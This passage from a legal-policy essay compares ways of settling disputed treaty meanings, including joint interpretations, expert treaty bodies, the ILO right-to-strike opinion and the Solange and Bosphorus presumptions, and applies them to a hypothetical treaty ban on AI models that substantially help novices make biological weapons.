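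Most arbitrators have rejected the EU's position. The lawyer Daniel Müller counted more than 60 awards and decisions against it, under this treaty and bilateral ones, and one in its favour. A tribunal seated in Stockholm made that one decision, in Green Power v Spain (2022). By October 2024, two tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, had also declined jurisdiction by majority. Vinson & Elkins' *A(nother) Turning Point for Intra-EU ECT Disputes?* reports that they did so because the states had transferred competence to the EU, an argument that does not depend on the declaration. But in ICSID's *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), a majority again accepted jurisdiction over an intra-EU claim, though the tribunal then dismissed the claim on the merits.

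The Singapore International Commercial Court explained in detail why the declaration failed when a state asked it to set aside an award to two British companies. In *DNZ v DOA and another*, Maniam, Hascher and Ramsey (2026) held that neither the 2024 declaration nor a similar one from 2019 was a subsequent agreement. They reasoned that even if "the parties" could mean only some of a treaty's parties, the EU states had not agreed among themselves, since only 22 had signed in 2019 and Hungary had taken a different position both times. The judges also held that each party owes the duty to arbitrate to all the others, so two states cannot treat it as a bilateral arrangement. Singapore's High Court reached a similar conclusion the next month in a case against Spain, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's High Court Rejects Spain's State Immunity Defence*.

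Courts within the EU have followed the CJEU, so whether an investor can enforce an award can depend on where the arbitration had its seat or where the investor tries to collect. The attempt to settle the meaning of Article 26 has left it with different meanings inside and outside the EU. All these rulings came before the new agreement entered into force, but Hungary and the parties outside the EU still have not consented to that agreement.

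### Applying both models to the biological-weapons ban

In the invented dispute over biological weapons, four bodies disagreed about the terms "deployment" and "substantial". Suppose all the parties to the treaty now adopt a joint interpretation with three elements:

- Deployment begins when anyone outside the company has access.
- Testers measure the model's help with its safeguards removed.
- Help is substantial if it at least doubles a novice's success at any stage, compared with using the internet alone.

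The ban then applies, because outside biologists already have access and, without safeguards, the model triples a novice's success rate. The regulator and the court would have to abandon their conclusion that the model is permitted, and the safety institute would have to stop counting purely internal use as deployment.

A joint interpretation works only if it binds national bodies. NAFTA's clause bound arbitrators, so the same clause here would leave the regulator and the court free to keep their own readings. The court also applies a national criminal statute, and might insist that its legislature adopt the new definition first.

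Suppose that only the EU and a dozen other states declare that internal use counts as deployment. On the Singapore court's reasoning, the declaration would not be a subsequent agreement and would not bind the United States or China. Its signatories could still hold their own developers to the stricter reading, since this takes no protection away from anyone else.

A group of parties can adopt a stricter reading of a red line among themselves much more easily than a laxer one. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties modify a treaty among themselves only if they leave the other parties' rights intact and do not defeat the treaty's purpose. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread to any country, so the states that host developers could not release one another from a ban on such help without affecting the other parties' rights.

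### Interpretation or amendment

The Pope & Talbot tribunal's objection matters because an amendment had to go through each country's domestic approval procedures, whereas three ministers adopted the NAFTA note by signing it. If ministers can call any change an interpretation, they can bypass their legislatures. The Methanex tribunal answered that the parties may change their treaty in any form they all accept. That answer is persuasive between governments, but less so for a red line, because the people the red line protects take no part in the decision.

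Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement forbids members to use interpretations in a way that would undermine the amendment procedure. The Appellate Body explained in 2008 that an interpretation clarifies existing obligations and does not modify their content. One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the words can bear the proposed meaning. "Substantial" can mean a doubling of the success rate, since regulators need some threshold. A declaration that the ban does not cover companies with defence contracts would add an exception that nothing in the text supports. A declaration that "deployment" never includes internal use is a harder case, because the word can bear that meaning but much of the protection would disappear.

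Canada argued that a tribunal may not question what the Commission calls an interpretation. If so, the parties could remove the substance of a red line and call the change an interpretation. Dervaird and colleagues replied that their duty included checking whether the Commission's statement really was an interpretation, which gives arbitrators the final say on where interpretation ends. The risk of giving arbitrators that power seems smaller if the treaty lets a tribunal reject only readings that the text cannot support.

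### Changing the meaning during a case

Canada also argued that an interpretation states what a provision has always meant, so it must apply to past events. The investor answered that Canada could not fairly reopen a finding that had already gone against it. The same problem could arise if a government persuaded its partners to adopt a lax reading while its own leading developer was on trial.

The EU–Canada agreement offers a partial solution because the committee can set a starting date for an interpretation, and the CJEU's opinion protects pending cases. For an AI ban, the parties could also treat penalties separately from prevention. A stricter reading could require a developer to withdraw access to a model immediately, unless its weights were already public, without a fine for having released it under the earlier reading.

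### Unanimity or a qualified majority

States are least likely to adopt a joint interpretation when they disagree, which is when they most need one. The NAFTA ministers acted less than four months after the Pope & Talbot ruling because investors were suing all three governments and none of them wanted the broader reading. Disagreements over an AI red line would more often set governments against each other, and under a unanimity rule the state with the lax reading could veto any correction, much as single states have blocked consensus at nuclear review conferences.

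Supporters can reply that parties could agree on an interpretation early, before anyone knows who will lose by it. Ministers did this at Doha, where they agreed on the six-month interval years before the clove cigarette ban. Parties could likewise agree on a test for "substantial" help before any developer has a model that fails it.

If a qualified majority can adopt an interpretation, no single state can veto it. Under Article IX:2, about 125 WTO members could bind the rest to an interpretation, but the organisation works by consensus and has not used this power. Outvoted states can also ignore the result or withdraw. That would be especially damaging for an AI treaty. Three-quarters of the world's states could adopt a strict reading over the objections of the United States and China, but if those two ignored it or withdrew, it might govern few of the most advanced models.

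The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has a more careful voting rule. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states that host leading developers and a majority of the rest. Its drafters would have to define the first group broadly. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each could again block a decision.

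## Expert treaty bodies and states that reject their readings

A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would still let governments decide what an AI red line means, and some of them have developers to protect. Many human rights and labour treaties have an expert treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors how states apply the treaty and comments on its meaning. These comments usually don't bind states.

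Supporters of these committees point to their competence, their continuity and their independence from the states they judge. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency run jointly by governments, employers and workers, has had a Committee of Experts since 1926. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the committee's 20 members serve in an individual capacity. They review governments' reports on how they apply ILO conventions, along with information from trade unions and employers' associations. A court may interpret a given convention once in several decades, while the experts see it applied in many countries year after year, so they learn which phrases governments exploit and can treat similar cases alike.

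Routine reporting is also useful for a red line because lax readings seldom reach a court. Without a lawsuit, an expert body can ask every government what it has done about the ban and criticise those that have done nothing.

States that reject expert readings argue mainly that they never agreed to be bound by them. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), for example, the 18-member Human Rights Committee can study states' reports and issue "general comments", but the treaty does not oblige states to adopt the Committee's interpretations. If those interpretations were binding, a few experts could widen a treaty after national parliaments had approved it in a narrower sense. Governments elect the Committee's members but cannot appeal against what they write.

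### General Comment 24 and its three opponents

These two positions came into conflict in the 1990s over reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some provisions. By November 1994, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made 150 reservations. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before age 18, which Article 6 forbids.

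States may not make reservations that defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and the other parties are normally responsible for objecting to those that do. In General Comment 24 (1994), the Human Rights Committee argued that this system suits human rights treaties badly. States do not exchange human rights obligations with one another as they exchange tariff cuts, so they have little reason to object when another state excludes some. The Committee concluded that it had to determine for itself whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant. It also said that an incompatible reservation would generally be severable, so the state would stay bound by the Covenant without the benefit of the reservation.

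The United States, the United Kingdom and France each sent written objections in 1995. The American government denied that the Covenant gave the Committee the power to issue binding interpretations. It called its reservations an integral part of its consent and warned that if one were ineffective, its whole ratification could be void. France maintained that only the parties could judge whether a reservation was compatible with the treaty, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

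Britain objected more narrowly. It accepted that the Committee had to form a view of a reservation when its work required this, but disliked the word "determine", which suggested a binding ruling. It also denied that the Committee could hold a state to a provision the state had refused to accept.

The Committee told the United States in 1995 that its reservation on young offenders was incompatible with the Covenant. The United States kept the reservation, and American states went on executing young offenders until the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the US Constitution forbids it.

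Trinidad and Tobago reacted more drastically, by withdrawing from the Covenant's optional complaints procedure. It had entered a reservation to stop prisoners under sentence of death from using the procedure, and the Committee disregarded the reservation in 1999. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew the next year, so all its residents lost the right to complain to the Committee. A state that hosts a leading AI developer could likewise leave a monitoring system if it found the system's readings too strict.

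The International Law Commission proposed a compromise in its 2011 guide to reservations. Monitoring bodies may assess whether a reservation is valid, but an assessment has no more legal force than the treaty gives the document containing it. The Commission presumes that a state with an invalid reservation remains bound by the treaty as if it had made no reservation. The state can refuse to be bound on those terms, but it should say so within 12 months of the monitoring body's assessment.

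The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. A state that wanted to exempt its own laboratories would then have to argue for a narrow reading of a word such as "deployment", which would reopen the argument about the experts' authority.

### "Great weight" in Diallo and Qatar v. United Arab Emirates

The International Court of Justice holds that it must take a committee's reading of a treaty into account but is not bound by it. It set out this position in a 2010 judgment on Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Congolese authorities had detained and then expelled in 1996 after 32 years in the country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to expel a lawfully resident foreigner only by a decision reached "in accordance with law". The Court held that an expulsion must comply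 with domestic law, that this law must itself be compatible with the Covenant, and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary.

The Human Rights Committee had read the provision the same way. The Court wrote that it was "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee, but that it should give "great weight" to the interpretation of an independent body created specifically to supervise the treaty. It reasoned that both individuals and states are entitled to clear and consistent law.

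That principle was easy to apply in Diallo because the Court agreed with the Committee. In Qatar v. United Arab Emirates (2021), the Court disagreed with a different expert committee. The Emirates had broken off relations with Qatar in June 2017, ordered Qataris to leave within 14 days and barred other Qataris from entering. Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination, which forbids distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The convention's expert committee had held since 2004 that unequal treatment based on citizenship can be racial discrimination if it lacks a legitimate aim or is disproportionate. It relied on this view in 2019 when it allowed a parallel complaint by Qatar to proceed.

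The Court decided by 11 votes to 6 that "national origin" does not include current nationality. It reasoned that people have their origin from birth but their nationality can change, and that the convention exempts distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. It therefore had no jurisdiction over Qatar's claim. It wrote that it had carefully considered the committee's position but reached a different conclusion by applying the customary rules of interpretation. It hardly explained where the committee had gone wrong, so other committees learned little about what makes a reading persuasive.

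### The ILO's experts and the right to strike

The ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects workers' freedom to form trade unions but does not mention strikes. Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and the ILO's supervisory bodies gradually interpreted those words to include a right to strike.

In 1959, the Committee of Experts saw only a "possibility" that a ban on strikes might run counter to the Convention. By 1973, it considered a general ban a considerable restriction on unions' freedom to organise their activities, and in 1992 it stated that Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes". The Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints and draws its 18 members equally from governments, employers and workers, reached the same view. So did five commissions of inquiry into complaints against particular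 countries, in reports dating from 1971 to 2023.

Employers' representatives had disputed this reading since 1989, and also disputed the experts' authority to interpret the Convention at all. Under Article 37 of the ILO's constitution, questions about the meaning of its conventions go to the International Court of Justice. The employers argued in 2013 that the ILO could not give the Committee of Experts the same power without amending the constitution. They wanted every committee report to carry a warning that the experts' views were neither legally authoritative nor binding.

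The dispute had already stopped part of the ILO's supervision. Each year, a conference committee of governments, employers and workers chooses serious cases from the experts' reports and questions the governments concerned. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the implied right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases of non-compliance, even those about other labour standards. Since then it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87.

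After years of failed negotiations, the ILO's 56-member Governing Body voted on 10 November 2023 to ask the Court whether the Convention protects the right to strike. The vote was 33 to 21 with two abstentions, according to *The Right to Strike*, an analysis by CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute.

### The Court's answer of 21 May 2026

The Court held, by ten votes to four, that the Convention protects the right to strike. It started from the text, reasoning that a strike is an "activity" in the ordinary sense and that the Convention defines workers' organisations by their purpose of furthering and defending workers' interests. It also found that protecting strikes served the Convention's aim of guaranteeing freedom of association.

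Some participants argued that the experts' statements were subsequent practice showing how the parties understood the Convention. The Court disagreed, because that rule concerns the conduct of the parties. Experts' statements can matter under that rule only if they prompt or refer to state practice that establishes the parties' agreement. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but a number had opposed it, so the Court held in paragraphs 86 and 87 that there was no agreement. A few objecting states can therefore prevent decades of expert readings from becoming the parties' own interpretation.

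States that reject an expert body's readings cannot keep them out of the case, however. Supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention do not require agreement among all the parties, so the Court could use the readings to confirm the meaning it had already found. It repeated the Diallo principle in paragraph 117. In the next paragraph, it acknowledged that the ILO's bodies differ from the expert committees in its earlier cases, but reasoned that both monitor how states carry out a convention. It therefore gave the ILO bodies' statements "great weight" as well, while noting, with citations to Diallo and Qatar v. United Arab Emirates, that it need not follow them. In paragraph 119, it said that the statements confirmed its own reading.

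On the Court's stated reasoning, the experts' reading did not decide the outcome in Diallo, in Qatar's case or in the strike opinion. Experts had more influence on the strike opinion indirectly. The Court relied on two human rights covenants as other relevant rules of international law. One explicitly protects the right to strike, but the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions only freedom of association. The Court noted that the Human Rights Committee had read that covenant as covering strikes for more than 25 years.

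The Court also had to deal with four parties to Convention No. 87 that had joined neither covenant. For one of them, Saint Lucia, the only evidence it gave was that nothing showed the government had objected to the ILO bodies' interpretation. In 2018, the International Law Commission had warned against presuming that a state's silence counts as subsequent practice accepting an expert body's reading. The Court drew its inference under a different clause, but cautious governments now have a reason to object in writing to every expert reading they dislike.

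The Court found that the parties' open disagreement ruled out subsequent practice, yet it used the covenants to find a "common understanding" among the same parties. It justified this on the ground that the four objecting states in the proceedings (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) had not excluded the right to strike when they joined the covenant that names it. But a state can accept a right to strike in one treaty and still deny that another treaty contains it. According to CEBRI, all four dissenting judges thought that persistent objections ruled out a common understanding. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the Court's conclusion but thinks it needed reasoning more consistent with state consent.

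### Tomka, Bhandari and Tladi on the experts' weight

Julia Emtseva's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes the judges' disagreements about the supervisory bodies. Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought that the bodies, especially the Committee of Experts, had not interpreted the treaty rigorously at all. He added that the Court should not have treated the bodies' position as authoritative guidance, because states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" it.

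Tomka had some evidence from the drafting history. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat noted that several governments had emphasised, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed convention concerned freedom of association and not the right to strike. The majority called the history inconclusive because the discussion had mostly been about public officials. That fairly describes the questionnaire that governments answered, but the secretariat's remark was more general and is hard to reconcile with the experts' later reading.

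Judge Dalveer Bhandari voted with the majority but wanted to give the statements "due weight" instead of "great weight". He argued that "great weight" came from cases about human rights committees with a quasi-judicial role, whereas the ILO's bodies work within a structure that represents governments, employers and workers. He would weigh each statement separately, according to the body's character, its expertise and the degree of consensus behind the statement. His distinction fits the Committee on Freedom of Association better than the Committee of Experts, whose members do not represent any of these groups. His method would still be useful for AI, because one institute might have tested a hazard for years while another has only an opinion about it.

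Judge Dire Tladi, also in the majority, objected to classifying expert bodies' statements under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. The Court had often relied on such statements without assigning them to a particular article, and he thought it premature to do so now. If other courts adopt the classification, an expert reading, however well informed, can only confirm the text's meaning when a judge finds that meaning clear and its result reasonable.

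### What the Court left undecided

The workers' group had originally proposed a second question for the Court, on whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and, if so, to specify the right's scope, limits and conditions of use. The Governing Body removed this question before the vote. In paragraph 59, the Court declined to reintroduce what the ILO had deliberately left out. Tomka thought the Court had answered the question anyway by giving the experts' statements great weight.

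Paragraph 140 leaves open the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. The Court did not decide, for example, whether hospital staff may strike or how much notice a union must give. The supervisory bodies have already answered many of these questions. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*, the decisions of the Committee on Freedom of Association are likely to hold up, partly because governments, employers and workers reached them by consensus before 2012.

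Vogt, who chairs a network of workers' lawyers, writes in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike under Convention No. 87* that the opinion affirms the Committee of Experts' competence to interpret and comprehensively rejects the employers' challenge. That goes further than paragraph 59 allows. The Court explained how much weight it would itself give to the experts' statements, and imposed no duty on governments or employers to accept them. The employers also still object to the process. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, a statement on the decision to go to court, the International Organisation of Employers acknowledges a right to strike but wants the ILO's members to negotiate its scope and limits.

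The opinion is not binding, so its effect depends partly on what the ILO does next. The Governing Body promised to consider "appropriate follow-up action" once it had the Court's answer (International Court of Justice, 2023). It met in Geneva in November 2026 and re-elected Gilbert Houngbo as the ILO's Director-General. He has pledged to strengthen the organisation's supervisory functions, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026). News coverage of the session does not appear to mention any decision on the opinion.

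### Scientific panels and AI red lines

Opponents of these expert bodies objected mostly to their claims to interpret, and much less to their gathering of information. Britain accepted in 1995 that the Human Rights Committee had to form views to do its work, and the ILO's employers took part in a system that had collected governments' reports for decades. An AI treaty could build on this difference. In the invented dispute over biological weapons, a panel of scientists could report how often novices succeeded with the internet alone, with the model and its safeguards, and with the safeguards removed. A government that doubted the figures could repeat the test. If the panel called the increase "substantial", it would be deciding how much risk the parties had agreed to tolerate, which training in biology does not qualify it to do.

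Existing mandates largely follow this division. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, and the Office decides what to do.

States do not always accept experts' findings of fact either, especially when a finding assigns blame. In 2018, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia opposed the mandate, and both Russia and Syria rejected the investigators' later findings against the Syrian air force. A government would probably similarly resist a finding that a model made by one of its companies can help people make a pathogen.

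A panel can also settle a rule's meaning through its choice of test, for example by testing models only without their safeguards. It could avoid this by publishing results for each plausible reading, with safeguards on and off, and for single laboratory stages as well as the whole task. Regulators, courts or the parties would then have to choose a reading openly.

Negotiators might still want experts to interpret the ban, because the parties may be unable to agree on a threshold or may need one quickly. The treaty should then expressly give the experts that authority, since the ILO never settled whether its own experts had it, and this weakened its supervision. The treaty could provide that the panel's reading takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected and given reasons. Silence would count as acceptance because the parties had agreed to that rule. Such a clause would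 probably produce a common reading for most states, but the state with the most to lose from a strict reading would be the most likely to object.

A court could hear that objection only if it had jurisdiction. The ILO's constitution already provided a route to the International Court of Justice. A new AI body would need the UN General Assembly's authorisation to request an advisory opinion, although the Assembly can request one itself on any legal question. The answer could still come late. The ILO's experts took 33 years to move from a "possibility" to a firm reading, and the Court took another two and a half years to answer a request the Governing Body had marked urgent.

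## Presumptions of equivalent protection between courts

The ILO's employers and experts argued for decades over who had authority to interpret Convention No. 87. European courts have faced a similar question about fundamental rights and have mostly managed it without deciding which court ranks higher. Under a presumption of equivalent protection, a reviewing court assumes that another legal system protects a right adequately unless someone shows otherwise. The court keeps its power to object to that system's acts, but uses it only when the system fails to provide adequate protection.

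Supporters value the arrangement because neither court has to accept the other as its superior, which helps where states would never agree on a final interpreter. Open conflict is rare because each court objects only to serious failures. The chance of an objection also gives the other system a reason to improve, so standards should rise over time.

### From Solange I to Solange II

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed the approach in two decisions named after the German word *solange*, "as long as". In the first case, a trading company lost a deposit under the rules of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, because it had used only part of its licence to export ground maize. A Frankfurt court asked the CJEU whether the rules were valid, and the CJEU upheld them in 1970. The Frankfurt court still doubted that they respected the rights in Germany's constitution, the Basic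 Law, so it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

In its *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974), the Federal Constitutional Court observed that the Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no codified catalogue of fundamental rights. As long as the Community lacked an adequate catalogue adopted by a parliament, German courts could ask the Constitutional Court to review a Community rule against the Basic Law after the CJEU had ruled on it. The Constitutional Court could not declare the rule invalid, but it could stop German authorities from applying it. The judges upheld this power of review by five to three, then held unanimously that the contested deposit rules violated no German right.

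The second case concerned a company that wanted to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange II-decision* (1986) describes how European law had changed in the meantime. The CJEU at first refused to consider complaints based on German constitutional rights. It later recognised fundamental rights as general principles of Community law, and held in its Nold judgment that it could not allow measures incompatible with the rights in member states' constitutions. In 1977, the Community's main institutions jointly promised to respect these rights. All the member states had also joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

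The Community still had no catalogue of rights of its own, but the German judges accepted the joint declaration, which the European Parliament had also adopted, as a sufficient substitute and relaxed the condition they had set in 1974. They announced unanimously that they would stop reviewing Community legislation against German fundamental rights as long as the Community generally protected rights to a substantially similar standard. They did not examine whether the rules on mushrooms had violated the importer's rights, because an isolated error would not be enough for them to resume reviewing Community legislation.

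The dates weaken the evidence from this sequence that a conditional threat raises standards. The CJEU decided Nold on 14 May 1974, 15 days before Solange I, so Solange I cannot have caused Nold, which the Constitutional Court later called the essential step. However, the Frankfurt court's question had been pending in Germany since 1971, and the CJEU may have acted partly to avoid a hostile answer. Since 1986, the Constitutional Court has never found that European protection has generally failed. In 2020 it refused to follow the CJEU on bond purchases, but on the separate ground that EU bodies had exceeded their powers.

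### Bosphorus v. Ireland

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, enforces the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 states, including every EU member. Nobody can sue the EU there because it has not joined the Convention, but people can sue a member state for carrying out EU law. A state could then face incompatible obligations under EU law and the Convention.

Ireland was in this position after it impounded an aircraft in 1993 that Bosphorus, a Turkish charter company, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. A Community regulation implementing UN sanctions required the seizure. The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the regulation covered the aircraft, and the CJEU held that it did. Bosphorus, which had lost about three years of a four-year lease, complained to the Strasbourg court that Ireland had violated its right to property.

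The Strasbourg court reasoned in five steps in 2005:

1. Ireland remained responsible for its authorities' acts, even those that Community law required. Otherwise, states could escape the Convention by transferring powers to an international organisation.
2. Such an act is justified as long as the organisation protects rights in a way at least equivalent to the Convention, both in the content of the rights and in their supervision. "Equivalent" means comparable, not identical.
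3. The Community met this standard, although the court could reconsider if its protection changed.
4. The court therefore presumed that a state complies with the Convention when it does no more than carry out its Community obligations.
5. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient".

The court later summarised two conditions for the presumption. The state must have had no discretion, and the EU's system for supervising fundamental rights must have been used to its full potential, usually through a preliminary reference to the CJEU. Ireland met both conditions, and the court ruled unanimously in its favour.

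The court dealt with manifest deficiency in one short paragraph. Imamović (2024), in *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR*, criticises the court for not making clear what would count as manifest or why an ordinary deficiency should not be enough. Six of the judges agreed with the result but warned of double standards between states that belong to such organisations and states that do not.

### How later cases changed the presumption

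In Michaud v. France (2012), a lawyer challenged rules that required lawyers to report suspicions of money laundering. The Strasbourg court refused to apply the presumption because France was implementing a directive, which left it some choice of means, and because France's highest administrative court had declined to refer the case to the CJEU. The judges therefore reviewed the rules in full, but found no violation.

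In Avotiņš v. Latvia (2016), Latvian courts had enforced a debt judgment that a Cypriot court gave against Avotiņš in his absence. EU law gave the Latvian courts no discretion. They had not consulted the CJEU, but Avotiņš had not asked them to, and the Strasbourg judges said they would apply the second condition without "excessive formalism". The judges found a "regrettable" defect in the Latvian proceedings but did not consider it manifest, because Avotiņš could have appealed in Cyprus.

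The court relaxed the second condition but placed a new limit on mutual trust, the principle that EU states presume that other members respect fundamental rights. Imamović explains that a national court may skip a check because it trusts another state, and the Strasbourg court may then limit its own check because it trusts the EU. The court therefore required national judges to examine any serious and substantiated complaint that the protection of rights is manifestly deficient and that EU law cannot remedy this.

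An applicant rebutted the presumption for the first time in Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France (2021). France had surrendered both men to Romania under European arrest warrants, which oblige EU states to hand over suspects and convicts. Under a test the CJEU set in 2016, a judge with evidence of poor prison conditions must determine whether the particular person faces a real risk of inhuman treatment. The Strasbourg court held that the presumption applied to Moldovan's case but that the protection was manifestly deficient, because the French courts had enough information about Romanian prisons to recognise the risk to him. Julié and Fauvarque (2021), in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France*, note that the court had never before found that executing such a warrant violated the Convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

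Bivolaru had refugee status in Sweden, and France's Court of Cassation had refused to ask the CJEU how that status affected the warrant. The question was new, so the Strasbourg court held that the presumption did not apply. He still lost, mainly because he had not substantiated his claim.

### EU accession to the Convention

The presumption exists partly because the EU is not a party to the Convention. The Lisbon Treaty has required the EU to join since 2009, but it had not done so as of 5 December 2026. After the CJEU rejected the first draft agreement in 2014, negotiators provisionally agreed on most of a revised text in March 2023. They left open the EU's foreign and security policy, where the CJEU has only limited jurisdiction.

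The CJEU clarified its jurisdiction over foreign policy in September 2024. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Legal aspects of the accession of the European Union* (2025) describes that ruling as a possible solution, but adds that only a new CJEU opinion could confirm it. The CJEU has scheduled a hearing on the revised text for 7 and 8 December 2026.

Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) should reject the current draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, as it rejected the previous one. In 2014, the CJEU objected to letting the Strasbourg court review foreign-policy acts that the CJEU could not review itself, and the EU treaties have not changed on this point. *Between lights and shadows. Towards a new Opinion of the Court* warns that the CJEU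 may also have received an incomplete draft, if the text is still the one from March 2023.

Even after a favourable opinion, the agreement would need a unanimous vote in the Council, the European Parliament's consent and approval by every member state (Council of the European Union, 2025). Imamović argues that the Strasbourg court should drop the presumption once the EU joins, because states with strong rights protection of their own do not receive this privilege.

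### Does the presumption let weak protection pass?

The first successful rebuttal of the presumption came after more than 15 years. That delay could mean that EU law usually protected people well or that the threshold for rebuttal was too high, so the outcomes of the cases are more informative than its length.

| Case | Did the presumption apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bosphorus (2005): seizure of an aircraft | Yes | No violation |
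| M.S.S. (2011): Belgium's transfer of an asylum seeker to Greece | No, because Belgium could have examined the claim itself | Violation |
| Michaud (2012): lawyers' duty to report clients | No | No violation |
| Povse (2013): Austria's enforcement of an Italian order to return a child | Yes | Complaint inadmissible |
| Avotiņš (2016): enforcement of a Cypriot judgment | Yes | No violation, despite a defect |
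| Moldovan (2021): surrender to Romania | Yes, but he rebutted it | Violation |
| Bivolaru (2021): surrender to Romania | No | No violation |

Applicants won one of the four cases where the presumption applied and one of the three where it did not. These are leading cases, not a representative sample, and there are too few to compare success rates. Moldovan won despite the presumption and Bivolaru lost without it, so the evidence about each man's situation mattered more in those cases than the standard of review.

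Avotiņš is the best evidence for the objection. The Strasbourg court found a defect that on its face violated the right to a fair trial, but let the result stand. The applicant might also have lost under full review, since he had not used his right to appeal. Pergantis considers the case law consistent with the logic of Bosphorus but unfair to applicants in *Recalibrating the ‘Strict Obligations’ Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*.

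There is also evidence that standards rose. Callewaert's *A matter of Cooperation, Trust, Complementarity, Autonomy and Responsibility* describes the two European courts as cooperating towards common standards on arrest warrants. In 2013, the CJEU held that states could refuse a warrant only on the grounds listed in EU legislation. Three years later, it accepted that a risk of inhuman prison conditions could also stop a surrender. In 2019, it applied the Strasbourg court's strong presumption that a prisoner with less than three square metres in a shared cell suffers inhuman treatment.

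The CJEU made these changes before anyone had rebutted the Bosphorus presumption. But the Strasbourg court had developed its standards on prison space in ordinary cases against the states that ran the prisons. No presumption limited its review in those cases. Conditional deference may therefore have worked well partly because the same court could also examine the underlying problem in full.

### A presumption for national AI licensing

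Suppose the treaty body in the biological-weapons example supervises national systems for licensing AI models. It could presume that a country's licences respect the red line if the system met three conditions:

- Tests measure how much the model helps novices with its safeguards removed.
- The regulator can refuse a licence without a minister's approval and does not depend on the developer for its results.
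- People other than the developer can challenge a licence before release.

The conditions for the presumption would have to settle some of the disputed meanings in advance. If they required only "adequate testing", one country could rely on the 12 per cent success rate with safeguards and another on the 30 per cent rate without them. Both could qualify, and the presumption would protect two conflicting readings of "substantial" help.

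The treaty body could adapt the Bosphorus conditions to individual licences. It would withhold the presumption if the regulator had granted a discretionary exemption from the agreed test or had refused to send a new question to independent review. Otherwise, it would intervene only for a manifest deficiency. One example would be a licence to publish the model's weights based on the 12 per cent result, which depends on the safeguards. Another would be a regulator ignoring evidence in its own files that users had already bypassed those safeguards, much as the French courts failed to act on what they knew about Romanian prisons. A late report or a minor error in recruiting volunteers would not count.

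A threshold this high suits errors that courts can repair and learn from. Avotiņš could have appealed in Cyprus, and the family in the Povse case could return to the Italian courts. The Strasbourg court ruled on the Bosphorus aircraft 12 years after Ireland impounded it, when money could still compensate the company. But if a regulator wrongly licenses the publication of model weights that help people make a pathogen, nobody can recall every copy. The standard from Solange II would be even more lenient, because a licensing system could make one disastrous error and still offer generally adequate protection.

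European courts already make exceptions to the presumption of equivalent protection when absolute rights are at stake. In 2015, Germany's Constitutional Court stopped the surrender of a man to Italy, where he had been convicted in his absence. It held that it would review individual cases where human dignity was at stake, even if EU protection was generally adequate. Under the CJEU's 2016 test for arrest warrants, a judge who finds a real risk of inhuman treatment must postpone the surrender until further information rules out the risk.

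An AI treaty could apply a similar rule to irreversible releases. A reasonable doubt about the licence, instead of a manifest deficiency, would be enough to delay publication of a model's weights until the licensing state had answered it. The treaty body could keep the presumption for access through the developer's own servers, which the developer can withdraw, although a user might get dangerous help first. Rival states could misuse the lower threshold to delay one another's models, so the treaty body would need its own testers to dismiss unfounded doubts quickly.

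## National courts that apply one treaty without a supreme tribunal

The presumption of equivalent protection links two European courts that apply different texts. Many other treaties leave a single text to the ordinary courts of dozens of countries, none of which can overrule the rest. Supporters of mutual reference think these courts can keep a treaty's meaning consistent if each reads the others' judgments and gives them weight. This is the least formal version of the coordination that Koskenniemi named as one of two remedies for divergence. It requires no new institution, and each country's highest court remains the final authority in that country.

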